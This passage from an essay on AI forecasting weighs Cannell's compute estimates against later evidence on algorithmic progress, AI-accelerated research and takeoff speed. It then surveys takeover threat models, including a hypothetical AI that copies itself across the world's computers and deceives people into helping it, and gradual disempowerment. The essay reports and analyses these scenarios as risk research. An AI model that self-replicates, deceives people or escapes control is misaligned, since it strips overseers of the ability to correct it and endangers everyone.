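|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.2 years | 2.2 | 115 |
| 100 times | 4.4 years | 4.4 | 230 |
| 1 million times | 13.3 years | 13 | 690 |

The gains may also depend on having more hardware. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements separately and concluded that those that help equally at every scale add up to less than a hundredfold gain over 11 years. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing, so an AI confined to one set of chips would miss part of that benefit. This supports Cannell's emphasis on hardware, though it doesn't rule out another design as good as the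 transformer.

Cannell's most testable forecast was that AGI would take roughly as much computing to train as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. Grok 4's total is 25 times GPT-4's and five times the top of Cannell's range. Models trained since GPT-4 are far better at mathematics and programming, but people still disagree about whether any of them is AGI. If a model meets most people's standard at 100 times GPT-4's computing, Cannell's forecast will have been too low by a factor of 100, which is fairly close for a forecast based on the brain.

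Better software also changes what the forecast means, because "GPT-4-scale computing" produces more capable models each year. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in training, roughly a sixth of GPT-4's total, and outperformed the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. The forecast could therefore still turn out to be right with later algorithms.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Mishka described a takeoff that needs no miraculous algorithm, in which a company creates an AI that can do the work of the company's research staff, runs many copies, and has them develop a better one. Another commenter expected the first few generations to take a few months each and to improve by less than a factor of two each time. This commenter expected software to get between 10 and 1,000 times better in total within 6 to 12 months, after which further gains would have to wait for new hardware. Cannell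 said that much of Mishka's description sounded like something he would write.

A hundredfold gain in that time would require research to go four to nine times as fast as it did from 2012 to 2023. Early measurements were well below this. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. By February 2026, METR thought newer tools probably did speed programmers up, but it could no longer measure the effect well, partly because many programmers didn't want to work without AI.

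Developers report larger effects. In Anthropic's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), employees estimated that AI made them 50 percent more productive, up from 20 percent a year earlier. When Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff for the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the median estimate was 100 percent. METR's first experiment is a reason to be careful with such estimates, but they have risen quickly.

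Faster programming doesn't speed up research by the same factor. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half still takes as long. That half may include training runs, which need chips however clever the researcher is. For research to go 700 times as fast, no more than 1/700 of the work could stay at its old speed. This is a better argument against a takeoff within a week than any argument about synapses, but it doesn't rule out a takeoff within a year.

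Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden reached a similar view in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), a study of what might happen once AI can do all AI research. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that software alone would then produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

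Critics also objected that a fast takeoff needs only one open route, whether better software, better chips or something nobody has thought of. If someone is 90 percent sure that each of three independent routes is closed, the chance that all three are closed is only 73 percent. Cannell needed to disprove only one step of the particular story he was attacking, but doing so doesn't show that the other routes are unlikely.

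### Takeover without a wasteful brain

Recent arguments that AI could take over rarely depend on how much energy synapses waste. *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky and colleagues at his institute published in 2025, argues that AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long. One reason it gives is that getting ten times the computing power can be as simple as connecting ten times as many GPUs, which is "easier than expanding the human birth canal".

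Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes the older scenario in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. He still expects something like it, from a new kind of AI closer to the brain. The human cortex is his main evidence that a simple and powerful learning algorithm exists, so his argument gets stronger if the brain is efficient. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (2025), with Liron, he put the probability of doom at 90 percent, though he expected language models to plateau. He had written earlier that he would be pessimistic even if controlling AI had an easy technical solution.

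Other routes to disaster don't require a sudden rise in intelligence. One of Cannell's critics feared that an AI only about as clever as a fairly intelligent person could copy itself across the world's computers and deceive people into helping it. Punishment deters human criminals because they care what happens to them, but such an AI might not care if someone deleted a few of its copies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI seizing it, as companies and governments come to depend less on human work and so have less reason to serve human interests. This is close to the slow economic defeat that Cannell thought most likely if AI did lead to extinction.
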